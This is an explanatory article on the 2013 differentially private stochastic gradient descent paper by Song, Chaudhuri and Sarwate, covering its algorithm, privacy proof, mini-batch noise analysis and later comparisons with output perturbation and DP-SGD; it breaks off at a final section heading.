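# The 2013 Paper by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate on Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent

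## What problem did the paper address, and what had been done before it?

*Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* is a four-page paper that Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate published in 2013 at GlobalSIP, an IEEE signal-processing conference. They proposed training a linear classifier on sensitive records by adding random noise at every step, so that someone who sees the finished classifier can infer little about any one person in the data. They found that the noise does far less harm when each step averages over a small group of records instead of using a single one. Researchers remember the paper mainly as a forerunner of DP-SGD, the 2016 algorithm by Martín Abadi and co-authors that underlies most private deep learning. Later papers sometimes call the 2013 method SCS13, after the authors' initials and the year.

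### Training a linear classifier

Take n records, each a vector x of d numbers with a label y that is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier is a weight vector w, and its prediction for a record is the sign of the inner product w·x. Logistic regression, a standard way of choosing w, minimises

J(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

The second term is the average loss. A record adds almost nothing to it when w·x is large and has the right sign, and adds more the further w·x is on the wrong side of zero. The first term, the regulariser, penalises long weight vectors, which makes the classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, and λ sets its strength. The regulariser also makes J curve upwards everywhere by at least λ, and several of the privacy proofs below depend on this.

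Gradient descent finds the minimum by starting somewhere and repeatedly moving against the gradient of J, the direction of steepest increase. Each such move needs a pass over all n records. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with one record at a time:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (λwₜ + ∇ℓ(wₜ; xₜ, yₜ)).

Here ℓ is the loss on a single record and ηₜ is the step size, which usually shrinks as training goes on. Any one record's gradient is a poor guide to the whole, but if the records come in random order the errors cancel on average. The mini-batch form takes a group Bₜ of b records and averages their gradients before moving:

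wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (λwₜ + (1/b) Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ)), the sum running over the records i in Bₜ.

Averaging shrinks the sampling error of a step by a factor of roughly √b, but one pass over the data then yields n/b steps instead of n.

For the logistic loss, the gradient on one record is −y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)), which is never longer than x. So if the learner first scales every record to length at most 1, no record's gradient can be longer than 1.

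### What differential privacy requires

A trained classifier can reveal its training data. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) gives the example of the support vector machine, which is closely related to logistic regression and whose solution often comes in a form that contains exact training records. The solution to logistic regression combines the records, but it still changes when one of them changes, and an attacker who already knew all the others could use this to learn about that one.

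Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits what such an attacker can learn. A randomised algorithm A satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

The bound works in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. Changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% at ε = 0.1, and by at most a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1. The privacy-software project OpenDP gives 0.01 to 1 as the usual recommendation for ε in lecture slides from 2025. An algorithm with no randomness whose output depends on the data can't satisfy the bound for any ε, because some output has probability 1 on one data set and 0 on a neighbouring one.

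The inequality above defines pure differential privacy. Approximate, or (ε, δ), differential privacy adds a small δ to the right-hand side, so the bound may fail with a small probability.

To satisfy the definition, an algorithm needs enough noise to hide one person's influence. That influence is measured by sensitivity, the most that a computed quantity can change when one record changes. For example, the average of n numbers between 0 and 1 has sensitivity 1/n. For a single number, adding noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked, with scale sensitivity/ε gives ε-differential privacy. For a vector with sensitivity s in Euclidean length, one can add a random vector b with density proportional to exp(−β‖b‖), where β = ε/s. Changing a record moves the true answer by at most s, so the density at any given output changes by a factor of at most exp(βs) = e^ε,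 as the definition requires. The noise has a uniformly random direction and an average length of d·s/ε, where d is the dimension of the vector, so it grows with the dimension even when the sensitivity stays the same.

Training by gradient steps releases or uses a series of noisy quantities, and composition rules give the total privacy loss. If T steps all read the same person's record and each is ε-private, the whole sequence is Tε-private, because the steps' e^ε factors multiply. Approximate privacy allows a tighter bound, which grows roughly with √T when each step's loss is small.

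Privacy losses do not add up across steps when each step reads different people's records. Suppose D and D′ differ only in a record that belongs to step k. Before step k, the two runs have identical distributions. At step k, the probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Later steps read identical records, so given the same earlier outputs, their distributions are identical too. The probabilities for the whole run therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε, however many steps there are. A learner that uses each record exactly once can use the full ε at every step, whereas one that rereads the data must divide ε among its steps.

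### Where earlier methods put the noise

Chaudhuri and Sarwate had already worked on private classifiers with Monteleoni. Their paper *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009; journal version 2011) studied two methods that do not change the training steps. The first, output perturbation, trains the classifier as usual and adds noise once, to the finished weights. The amount of noise depends on how far the minimum of J can move when one record changes. If records have length at most 1, replacing one changes the gradient of J by at most 2/n at every point. Because J has curvature at least λ, the minimum can then move by at most 2/(nλ).

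The noise can be large relative to the weights. With 10,000 records of ten features each, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the noise vector has an average length of 20. The true weight vector can be no longer than about 37, because any longer vector would have a higher J than the all-zero vector.

Their second method, objective perturbation, which Chaudhuri and Monteleoni had first proposed in 2008, adds a random linear term (1/n) b·w to J and then minimises the altered function. The size of b no longer depends on how far the minimum can move, but the loss function must also have a bounded second derivative, as logistic loss does. In their experiments, Chaudhuri and colleagues found objective perturbation generally more accurate than output perturbation at the same ε. Both proofs concern the exact minimum, so further argument is needed to cover the vector that a solver returns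 when it stops early. This is a drawback for large data sets, where people use SGD to avoid solving the problem exactly.

Adding noise during training predates both methods and the definition of differential privacy. *Practical Privacy* (Blum, Dwork and colleagues, 2005) described a database whose trusted administrator adds Gaussian noise to every answer, and rebuilt several learning algorithms from such queries. One was the perceptron, which corrects a linear classifier by adding misclassified records to its weights. The private version cannot single out a record, so in each round it queries the database for a noisy count of all the misclassified records and a noisy sum of those records multiplied by their labels. It divides the sum by the count, adds the result to the weights, and stops once the count is so low that the noise would outweigh it.

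Each round of Blum and colleagues' algorithm is in substance a noisy gradient step over the whole data set, though they did not present it that way. The sum of the misclassified records, each multiplied by its label, is exactly the downhill direction for the perceptron's loss. Their privacy guarantee differed from differential privacy. Except with probability δ, it bounds how much the log-odds an observer assigns to any fact in one person's row can rise over T queries. The variance of the noise had to grow slightly faster than T, and each round used d + 1 queries.

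Explicit noisy gradient steps for logistic regression appear in *Probabilistic Inference and Differential Privacy* (Williams and McSherry, 2010). Williams and McSherry took the algorithm from the software that came with PINQ, a platform that *Privacy Integrated Queries* (McSherry, 2010) describes as giving analysts an SQL-like language whose every use satisfies differential privacy. The algorithm computes a noisy sum over all records, steps in that direction and repeats. Every step rereads everyone's data, so the number of steps must be chosen carefully. If there are too few, the classifier barely moves, but if there are too many, each step gets so small a share of ε that its direction is meaningless.

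Training with noisy gradients could work well when data were plentiful. On 17,500 artificial records that a straight boundary separates perfectly, Williams and McSherry measured an average error of 3.9% at ε = 0.1, compared with the 14.3% that Chaudhuri and Monteleoni had reported in 2008 for data from the same distribution. On 691 real diabetes records, the same algorithm had an error of 44%, compared with 19% for training without privacy. Williams and McSherry's own contribution was to treat the noisy gradients as evidence about the true weights. This reduced the error on the artificial records to 2.7% but did not reduce the error on the diabetes records.

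Each of these methods uses all the data at once, so none is stochastic in the sense of SGD. Jain, Kothari and Thakurta (2011), in *Differentially Private Online Learning*, studied learners that receive one data point at a time and must publish updated weights after each, as a search engine might when it learns which advertisements people click. The learner computes its next weights, publishes a noisy copy, and uses the noiseless version for the following update. A single data point's influence on the weights at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the noise can shrink too.

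The difficulty is that the learner makes T releases, as many as there are data points. Simply adding up the privacy losses would have required noise of order T/t at step t, enough to make the learner useless. Jain and colleagues used approximate privacy to reduce the noise to roughly √T/t. They showed that the total extra loss, compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, then grows only about as fast as √T, so the average extra loss per step approaches zero as T grows.

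In *Privacy Aware Learning* (2012), Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright had the people who supply the data add the noise, rather than the learner. In this local model, nobody trusts the learner. It sends the current weights to one person, who computes the gradient on their own record, randomises it so that it is still correct on average, and sends back only the randomised vector. The learner then uses that vector to take an ordinary SGD step. Each person takes part only once, so their privacy loss doesn't accumulate across steps.

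The noise is heavy, however, because each gradient must be noisy enough on its own to protect the person whose data produced it. In a September 2013 revision, Duchi and colleagues showed that at privacy level ε, n records with d features are only about as informative as nε²/d records without privacy protection. With ten features and ε = 0.5, a sample of 10,000 people is therefore about as informative as an unprotected sample of 250, up to a constant factor. They also proved that no method can do much better under the same local privacy rules.

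### Was it the first private SGD?

The 2013 paper was not the first work on differentially private gradient descent, at least in the ordinary sense of the term. Bassily and colleagues, who built on this work a year later, credit Williams and McSherry with the first study of gradient descent with noisy updates. They then cite three papers on stochastic variants, by Jain and colleagues, Duchi and colleagues, and Song and colleagues. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, also dates gradient perturbation to 2010. Both accounts leave out the 2005 perceptron, which is reasonable if only differential privacy proper counts.

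Narrowing the claim to SGD with private updates would arguably exclude the algorithm of Jain and colleagues, which adds noise to the published weights but not during training, but it would not exclude the work of Duchi and colleagues. Local privacy is a stronger guarantee than ordinary differential privacy and implies it. If each person sends only one message and that message is already ε-private, then everything the learner computes from the messages is ε-private too, including the final classifier.

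Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate seem to have shared this view. In *Learning from Data with Heterogeneous Noise using SGD* (2014), they credit Duchi and colleagues with proposing SGD under local privacy. They also attribute to them the privacy guarantee of the single-record update, which adds noise with density proportional to exp(−(ε/2)‖z‖) to the gradient. This is the 2013 update with batches of one record. They say only that their 2013 paper showed "empirically that using mini-batches significantly improves the performance" of private SGD.

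The local model also rules out averaging a mini-batch of b gradients before adding noise, because someone would have to see all b clean gradients, which the model forbids. A trusted party that holds the data can average them first and then add only enough noise to hide one person's share of the average. Williams and McSherry had averaged over everyone at every step, while Jain and Duchi and their co-authors had used one person's data at a time. Among the works that Bassily and colleagues list, only the 2013 paper tried group sizes in between.

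## How does the algorithm work, and why is it private?

The 2013 method is ordinary SGD with one extra term. For a single record, the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (λwₜ + ∇ℓ(wₜ; xₜ, yₜ) + Zₜ),

where Zₜ is a fresh random vector with density proportional to exp(−(ε/2)‖z‖). To draw one, the learner picks a uniformly random direction and, separately, a length from the Gamma distribution with shape d and scale 2/ε.

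For a mini-batch Bₜ of b records, the learner sums the b gradients, adds one noise vector to the sum and divides the result by b:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (λwₜ + (1/b)(Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Zₜ)), the sum running over the records i in Bₜ.

The distribution of Zₜ does not depend on the batch size, so a batch of 50 gets one fiftieth of the noise that a single record gets. The term λwₜ needs no separate noise because it depends only on the current weights, which the noise from earlier steps already protects. The learner goes through the data once, in n/b steps, and publishes the final weights.

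### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2013 paper guarantees pure ε-differential privacy for the whole run, regardless of the number of steps. It requires that the starting weights do not depend on the sensitive data, each record belongs to at most one batch, and each record's gradient always has length at most 1.

The limit on the gradient has to hold at every possible w, because the noise can push the weights anywhere. Logistic regression meets this limit once the learner has scaled every record to length at most 1. So does the hinge loss of the support vector machine, since its gradient is either zero or −yx. Squared loss does not, because its gradient, (w·x − y)x, can grow indefinitely as w grows. For a loss like that, the learner would have to confine the weights or clip the gradients, as DP-SGD later did for neural networks.

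Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate only sketched the proof in 2013, but it is short enough to give in full. Let D and D′ be identical except for one record in batch k, which is (x, y) in D and (x′, y′) in D′. Both runs choose their starting weights in the same way and read the same records before step k, so wₖ has the same distribution in both. Fix any value of wₖ, and let G and G′ be the sums of the batch's gradients under D and D′. The other b − 1 gradients are the same in both sums and cancel, which leaves

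‖G − G′‖ = ‖∇ℓ(wₖ; x, y) − ∇ℓ(wₖ; x′, y′)‖ ≤ 1 + 1 = 2.

The bound is 2 rather than 1 because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions. The update multiplies both the sum and the noise by ηₖ/b. The new weights therefore have sensitivity 2ηₖ/b, but the step size and batch size cancel when we compare this sensitivity with the noise, so we only need to analyze the noisy sum s = G + Zₖ.

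Zₖ is the usual vector noise for a sensitivity of 2, with β = ε/2. By the triangle inequality, the density of s under D divided by its density under D′ is

exp((ε/2)(‖s − G′‖ − ‖s − G‖)) ≤ exp((ε/2) · 2) = e^ε.

All the other steps use the same records in both neighboring datasets, so they add no privacy loss under the composition rule for disjoint records, and the whole run is ε-private.

This argument covers every intermediate weight vector as well as the last, so the learner could publish its weights after each step without weakening the privacy guarantee. The argument also requires, though the theorem's conditions don't state it, that the step sizes, λ and the assignment of records to batches not depend on what the records contain. A learner who tries several step sizes on the same sensitive data and keeps the best one has used each record several times.

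Song and colleagues wrote out the single-record case in an appendix to their 2014 follow-up. They also use the triangle inequality to bound the same ratio of densities by e^ε. They treat the sequence of weights as given in advance, but in a real run each weight vector depends on the earlier noisy gradients. The composition rule covers this dependence without further assumptions, because it compares the two runs given the same earlier outputs.

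### How long is the noise vector?

The noise Zₜ has mean length 2d/ε, which is 30 for 15 features and ε = 1. The gradient it masks has length at most 1. The noise spreads evenly over all 15 dimensions, but its component along the gradient still has a typical size of about 8, so a single step at b = 1 is close to a random jump. Dividing by b reduces the mean noise length to 3 for batches of 10 and 0.6 for batches of 50.

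Mini-batches also help ordinary SGD, but less, because averaging over b records divides the variance of the sampling error only by b. The algorithm adds privacy noise once per batch, regardless of the batch's size, so dividing that noise by b divides its variance by b².

Larger batches also mean fewer steps, which offsets part of this gain. For a rough estimate, suppose the learner raises the step size in proportion to b, so that a single pass can still move the weights equally far. The privacy noise in each step then moves the weights by the same amount at every batch size, but there are only n/b steps. Independent random moves add up as the square root of their number, so the total displacement from privacy noise falls as 1/√b, while the total displacement from sampling error stays the same. Batches of 50 would thus cut the accumulated privacy noise about sevenfold. The gain can't continue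 indefinitely, because steps that are too large overshoot the minimum, and the best batch size has to be found by experiment.

### Is the privacy local?

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate described their 2013 method as locally private, which is correct when each batch contains one record. Each person can then add Zₜ to their own gradient before sending it, as in the scheme of Duchi and colleagues, and by the density calculation above, that message is ε-private by itself.

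Hegedűs and Jelasity built a system of this kind on the 2013 update in *Distributed Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2016). Each phone or sensor in their network holds one record. The classifier moves between devices in random order, and each device makes one noisy update to it before passing it on. Every device tracks its own ε and can use all of it on one visit or split it, for example across five visits at ε/5 each, with five times the noise. A device that stays within its ε protects its owner's record even if an attacker controls the rest of the network.

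Several classifiers circulating at once would use up the same budgets, so the system has to keep exactly one in circulation even when phones go offline. Hegedűs, Berta and Jelasity added a protocol for this in *Robust Decentralized Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*. A device that receives no news of the classifier within a set timeout treats it as lost and restarts it from a saved copy. In simulations of 10,000 phones, based on records of when real phones were online, the average number of classifiers in circulation stayed between 1.0 and 1.1 as long as the timeout was not too short.

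Both Szeged papers, however, prescribe noise with a random direction and a length drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε, where the theorem requires the Gamma distribution. The average length is then 2/ε instead of 2d/ε. For the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in their tests, that is 2 instead of 1,568 at ε = 1. The density of this noise is also infinite at its centre when d is 2 or more, so the ratio of densities has no upper limit and the ε guarantee fails. If the experiments used the noise as described, their accuracy figures are too favourable to the 2013 update. The same mistake might explain why Hegedűs and Jelasity found this noise clearly better than independent Laplace noise on each coordinate.

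With larger batches, the algorithm is no longer locally private, because a trusted party must sum the gradients before adding the single noise vector. Without a trusted party, each person would have to add a full noise vector to their own gradient before sending it. The average of b such noisy gradients would contain b independent noise vectors, so its noise variance would fall only as 1/b, the same rate as sampling error.

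Song and colleagues use this second form of mini-batch in the appendix to their follow-up, where they work explicitly under local privacy. They calculate the expected squared length of the averaged noise as 4(d² + d)/(ε²b). For the 2013 update, the same calculation gives 4(d² + d)/(ε²b²). The table shows the square roots of these values for 15 features and ε = 1, which are slightly larger than the average lengths given earlier.

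| Batch size | One noise vector per batch (trusted party) | One noise vector per person (local privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 4.4 |

Under local privacy, the learner would need batches of 2,500 people to reduce the noise to 0.62. So the 2013 method can't offer local privacy and the full benefit of mini-batches at the same time. This doesn't affect Theorem 1, because ordinary differential privacy allows a trusted party to hold the data.

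Some arrangements fall between these extremes. For example, a hospital that already holds its patients' records can sum the gradients and add one noise vector before sending the result to the learner. Its patients then have to trust the hospital but not the learner.

Cryptography can also replace the trusted party. *Robust Fully Distributed Minibatch Gradient Descent with Privacy Preservation* (Danner, Berta and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol in which phones split their gradients into encrypted shares and pass them up a tree. The phone at the top obtains the total but no individual gradient. The protocol assumes that participants follow the rules, even if they are curious, and that no path to the top contains an unbroken chain of colluding phones above a set length. It does not add privacy noise, but Danner and colleagues cite earlier work on generating such noise jointly. The encryption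 is slow. They estimated that on phones, one batch of up to 67 people would take about 3 to 5 seconds with 100 features, depending on the strength of the encryption, and 75 to 256 seconds with 10,000.

### Different privacy levels for different sources

The single-record proof allows ε to differ from person to person, because each record's protection depends only on the noise in the step that uses it. The learner can therefore use more noise for some records than for others. Song and colleagues developed this idea in their follow-up, published in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* in February 2015. They consider two hospitals whose privacy policies set different values of ε, and ask how a learner should combine the hospitals' data.

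They first bound how large a noisy gradient can be. If the learner pulls the weights back whenever they grow longer than 1/λ, then λw and the record's gradient each have length at most 1, and their sum has squared length at most 4. The noise adds its own expected squared length, so the total is at most

4 + 4(d² + d)/ε².

For 15 features and ε = 1, the second term is 960. With 25 features, as in one of the paper's experiments, it is 26 at ε = 10 and about 289 at ε = 3, so by this measure a source with ε = 3 would be roughly eleven times as noisy as one with ε = 10. Halving ε always quadruples the term.

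Whether the cleaner data should come first depends on the step size. Song and colleagues proved this for steps of size c/t and a simple loss, −y w·x, whose gradient doesn't change with w. Noise added at step t moves the weights by c/t times its length, and the regulariser shrinks that displacement at every later step. If c is less than 1/λ, the shrinking is weak and early noise affects the final weights more, so the cleaner data should go first. If c is greater than 1/λ, early noise has mostly faded by the end, so the noisier data should go first. When c = 1/λ, noise from every step has the same effect on the final weights, so the order makes no difference. For any other c, mixing the two sources gives a result between those of the best and worst orders.

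The theorem compares each run with a noiseless run over the same data in the same order, so it isolates the harm from the added noise. It does not cover logistic loss, but the same pattern appeared in experiments that trained logistic regression on handwritten digits and on forest-cover records. Both experiments used batches of 50, with ε = 10 for 10% of the data and ε = 3 for the rest.

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate also let each source have its own step size. Their algorithm sets the step-size constant c to 1/λ for the first source, then picks the order of the sources and the value of c for the second that minimise an upper bound on the error. In experiments with 100 runs per setting, this worked better than one shared value of c, but when the second source was very noisy, leaving it out worked slightly better.

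Song and colleagues blame their upper bound, which overstates the size of a typical gradient and so produces a poor step size. With some of the other values they tried for the second source, even the very noisy data helped. They recommend calculating a plausible range and searching within it. However, each trial reads the sensitive records again, so unless the search uses fresh data or divides ε further, the final classifier no longer has the privacy level established by the single-pass proof.

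## What did the experiments show, and did the results hold up?

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate tested their method by training logistic regression on three data sets. They generated 10,000 artificial points in five dimensions, with classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly. They took 50,000 records from KDDCup99, a set of network connections marked as normal or attacks, and projected them to nine dimensions. They also projected the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 15 dimensions. Every run used ε = 1, λ = 0.0001 and a single pass through the data, with batch sizes from 1 to 50. They repeated the runs over 20 random orderings of the data and compared the value of the objective J with ordinary SGD's.

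With one record per batch, the private runs ended far from the non-private ones, but they nearly matched with batches of five on KDDCup99 and ten on MNIST. At those larger batch sizes, the noise still had an average length of 3.6 on KDDCup99 and 3 on MNIST, at least three times the length of any gradient. This made single steps unreliable, but much of the noise cancelled out over a full pass through the data, which took 10,000 steps on KDDCup99 and 6,000 on MNIST.

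Much larger batches made the result worse when the step size was 1/√t, because they leave fewer steps in a single pass over the data. Since gradients have length at most 1, T steps can move the weights a distance of at most about 2√T, which on MNIST is about 490 for single records, 155 for batches of ten and 69 for batches of 50. A step size of 10/√t reduced the problem by raising this limit tenfold, but it also multiplies the noise in every update by ten, so it only makes sense when the batch is large enough to keep the noise down.

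### Why did one step size do so badly?

On the artificial data, Song and colleagues also tried a step size of 1/(λt), a standard choice when the objective curves upwards by at least λ everywhere. The private runs had high variance, which the researchers attributed to how fast this step size decays.

A calculation from the paper's settings suggests that step size is the more likely cause. With batches of five, a pass over 10,000 points takes 2,000 steps. Over that pass, 1/(λt) falls from 10,000 to 5 when λ = 0.0001, while 1/√t falls from 1 to 0.022. The noise vector in this setting has an average length of 2, so with 1/(λt) the noise moves the weights about 20,000 in a random direction at the first step and about 10 at the last. By comparison, the weight vector that minimises J has a length of at most about 118. With 1/√t, the noise moves the weights about 2 at the first step and 0.045 at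 the last.

The follow-up paper showed that with step sizes of exactly 1/(λt), every step's noise counts equally in the final weights, so the fast decay does not lock in the noise from the early steps. Before any correction by the gradients, the noise from all 2,000 steps adds up to a displacement of about 490, compared with about 6 for step sizes of 1/√t.

### Was privacy free?

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate suggested that with moderate batches, privacy can come for "free". Their results support this for the value of J on these data sets, compared with ordinary SGD that also makes one pass. They didn't report test accuracy, which is what a user of the classifier would care about, and J is an imperfect guide to it.

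The low dimension also matters a great deal. Without the projection, the full 784 pixels of an MNIST image would require batches of over 500 to bring the average noise length down to 3, leaving about 115 steps in a pass. The 2013 experiments used only one value of ε, and stronger privacy would also reduce the number of steps. At ε = 0.1, the batches would have to be ten times as large to keep the noise in each step the same, leaving 1,000 steps on KDDCup99 instead of 10,000.

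The stated ε also does not account for normalising the features or choosing the learning rate, both of which use the data. Scaling each record by itself does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but a scale computed from the whole data set depends on everyone's records.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Differential Private Updates*, Wessels (2018) reran the experiments and got "more or less the same results". The private runs were volatile with single records but close to the ordinary runs with batches of five or ten. However, J barely changed beyond a batch size of five, so the thesis did not clearly show that very large batches do worse. The larger step size, 10/√t, gave very high values of J with single records and made little difference otherwise.

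Wessels also criticised KDDCup99 as a test. It contains many duplicate records, and an earlier analysis cited in the thesis found that 21 trained classifiers all gave the right answer on 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records. On a harder version without the duplicates, batches of five again nearly closed the gap. On a set of 3,279 web images with 100 features, the private runs remained somewhat worse at that batch size. The thesis also presents a test with cross-entropy loss as a change of loss function, but with two classes this is equivalent to logistic loss, so the test adds little.

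### The retest by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Kumar and colleagues, including Chaudhuri, ran a much larger comparison in *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent for in-RDBMS Analytics* (2016), published in final form in 2017 as *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*. They wanted to train private classifiers inside a database system. Their method, a form of output perturbation, runs ordinary SGD and then adds noise to the weights it returns. Their proof covers those weights rather than the exact minimum.

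The proof compares two runs of SGD that process their records in the same order, on data sets that differ in one record. The runs are identical until they reach that record. At that step, each run moves by at most the step size η times the maximum gradient length, which is 1 for logistic loss without a regulariser, so the runs end up at most 2η apart. The other steps use the same record in both runs, and they can't push the two sets of weights further apart if the loss is convex and smooth and η is not too large. Each pass therefore adds at most 2η, so the sensitivity after k passes with a constant η is at most 2kη.

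With a regulariser, each step also brings runs on datasets that differ in one record closer together. Wu and colleagues show that if the step size falls as 1/(λt), the sensitivity is proportional to 1/(λn) however many passes the learner makes. More passes then require no extra noise, whereas the 2013 method has to divide its ε among all the times it reads a record.

For training with batches of size b, they divide these sensitivities by b. This is correct for a constant step size but not for steps of 1/(λt), because larger batches mean fewer steps, so the values of 1/(λt) stay larger and cancel the gain from averaging. For example, with the loss −y w·x and steps of 1/(λt), one pass ends at exactly the average of the vectors yx divided by λ, whatever the batch size, so replacing one record can still move the weights by 2/(λn). The regularised tests used batches of 50, so the paper's proof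 does not establish the stated ε for output perturbation in those tests, and the accuracy figures may be too favourable to that method. The tests without a regulariser used a constant step size and don't have this problem.

Wu and colleagues compared their method, output perturbation, with the 2013 method and the 2014 algorithm of Bassily and co-authors. They used three main data sets: MNIST projected to 50 dimensions, a protein data set with 72,876 training records and 74 features, and a forest-cover data set with 498,010 training records and 54 features. All methods used batches of 50 and made five or ten passes over the data. When the settings were tuned on public data, output perturbation was more accurate in every test, and up to four times as accurate in some. When the settings were tuned privately, it was up to three times as accurate as the 2013 method.

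Private tuning left less data for training each classifier. The paper's procedure trains each candidate setting on a separate part of the data, then picks one with a randomised rule that favours settings that make few errors on a further, held-out part. The regularised tests had six candidates, so each classifier learned from only a seventh of the records.

The 2013 method did much better on the protein data than on MNIST, although its accuracy dropped sharply as ε fell. On the forest-cover data, output perturbation was nearly as accurate as non-private training at about ε = 0.05, while the 2013 method was much less accurate. Even on HIGGS, a particle-physics data set with 10.5 million records, the 2013 method was notably less accurate than non-private training at small ε.

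These results are for a modified version of the 2013 method. The original makes a single pass over the data, and Wu and colleagues extended it to several. They note that the noise then depends on the number of passes, but they don't give the formula. The simplest rule under pure privacy would split ε evenly across k passes, making every noise vector k times as long. Wu and colleagues tuned the number of passes only between five and ten, so their main accuracy tests didn't include the original single-pass version.

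MNIST was an especially hard case. Telling ten digits apart took ten classifiers, which shared the privacy budget equally. At a total ε of 1, each classifier had 0.1, and with five passes over the data, each pass would have had 0.02. With 50 features and batches of 50, the noise vectors would then have an average length of 100, compared with 3 in the 2013 experiment with batches of ten. Over the 6,000 steps, this noise would move the weights by about 300 if nothing corrected it, while the gradients could move them by at most about 155. Output perturbation without a regulariser would add a single noise vector of length 0.4 to weights that could have moved by up to 24. On these assumptions, the 2013 method had little chance of learning anything useful.

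The retest did confirm that mini-batches improve accuracy. In a test of output perturbation on MNIST with 20 passes over the data, accuracy rose from 45% with single records to 71% with batches of ten. Raising the batch size from 50 to 200 also improved the 2013 method, though it remained much less accurate than output perturbation. Wu and colleagues recommend batches of 50 to 200 and say their results agree with the 2013 finding.

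The 2013 method was also slower because it draws a new noise vector for every batch. It took two to six times as long at small batch sizes, though larger batches need fewer draws. The method was also harder to build into the database. Wu and colleagues needed about ten lines of Python for output perturbation, but dozens of lines of C for each of the other two methods, including the 2013 one.

### Does noise at the end always win?

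Output perturbation did not show the same advantage in later comparisons that allowed approximate privacy. In *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, Iyengar, Near and colleagues tested private classifiers on 13 data sets, including four from Uber. Their version of SGD with noisy gradients is based on the algorithm of Bassily and co-authors, but adds up privacy losses more tightly. For output perturbation, they used Wu and colleagues' method. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on the five public data sets with relatively few features, at ε = 0.1 for data sets with two classes and ε = 1 for those with more. The output-perturbation column is for the version with a constant step size.

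| Data set | Without privacy | Noisy gradients | Output perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 94.9% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| Adult (census records) | 84.8% | 78.5% | 77.4% |
| KDDCup99 | 99.1% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Forest cover, 7 classes | 71.2% | 65.0% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, 784 features | 91.5% | 68.6% | 68.0% |

The two private methods were about equally accurate. On RCV1, a set of news articles with 47,236 features, output perturbation reached 58.9% accuracy and the other method 55.1%. A refined form of objective perturbation was usually better than both. Iyengar and colleagues chose the best settings for each method without counting the search against the privacy budget, so a real deployment might be somewhat less accurate.

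Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported a clearer result in the other direction in *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*. In their experiments, also under approximate privacy, noisy gradients beat the other approaches "by a large margin" once the researchers used a tighter composition rule.

Yu and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the objective's curvature. The usual error bounds depend on the minimum curvature, which for regularised logistic regression can be as small as λ. Noise in the gradients pushes the weights in all directions, and the objective curves more steeply in most of them, so later steps pull the weights back faster than the minimum curvature would suggest. Yu and colleagues show that the error of training with noisy gradients depends on something closer to the average curvature along the path. For linear regression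 on four real data sets, the average curvature was between 0.19 and 0.40, while the minimum was always below 0.007. Output perturbation doesn't get this benefit because it adds its noise after the last step, so no later steps can correct it.

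## How does the 2016 DP-SGD differ, and what has lasted?

Bassily and colleagues published their noisy-gradient algorithm in 2014, a year after the paper by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate. The learner draws one record at random at every step, so it can use the same record many times instead of working through the data once. The privacy guarantee is approximate rather than pure, but in return the learner can take n² steps on n records instead of n.

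A step that uses one random record out of n has a 1/n chance of using any given person's data. As long as nobody outside knows which record was used, a step that would otherwise be ε′-private is 2ε′/n-private for the whole data set, an effect called amplification by sampling. Under pure privacy, the losses from n² such steps would add up to 2nε′. Under approximate privacy, the total can grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. That square root is n here, which cancels the n in the denominator of 2ε′/n.

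The extra steps matter because a learner that looks at only n gradients can't guarantee a total loss closer than about √n to the minimum, even without privacy. Bassily and colleagues identify this as the weakness of the 2013 method. Their algorithm gets within about √d/ε of the minimum, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no approximately private method can do much better. They also note that the 2013 method would get a much tighter guarantee from the same noise if it drew its batches at random. By their formulas, this change would lower ε from 1 to about 0.12 for the 2013 MNIST run with batches of ten, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

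All of this work concerned convex losses. Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov turned to neural networks in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), which describes a system where participants keep their own data and send noisy updates to a central server. They stated the privacy loss for each parameter separately, but a network has thousands of parameters. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues put the total ε for each participant on MNIST above several thousand, which gives no practical protection. Shokri and Shmatikov's paper was still influential, and ACM SIGSAC lists it among the 2025 winners of the ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award.

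### The two algorithms side by side

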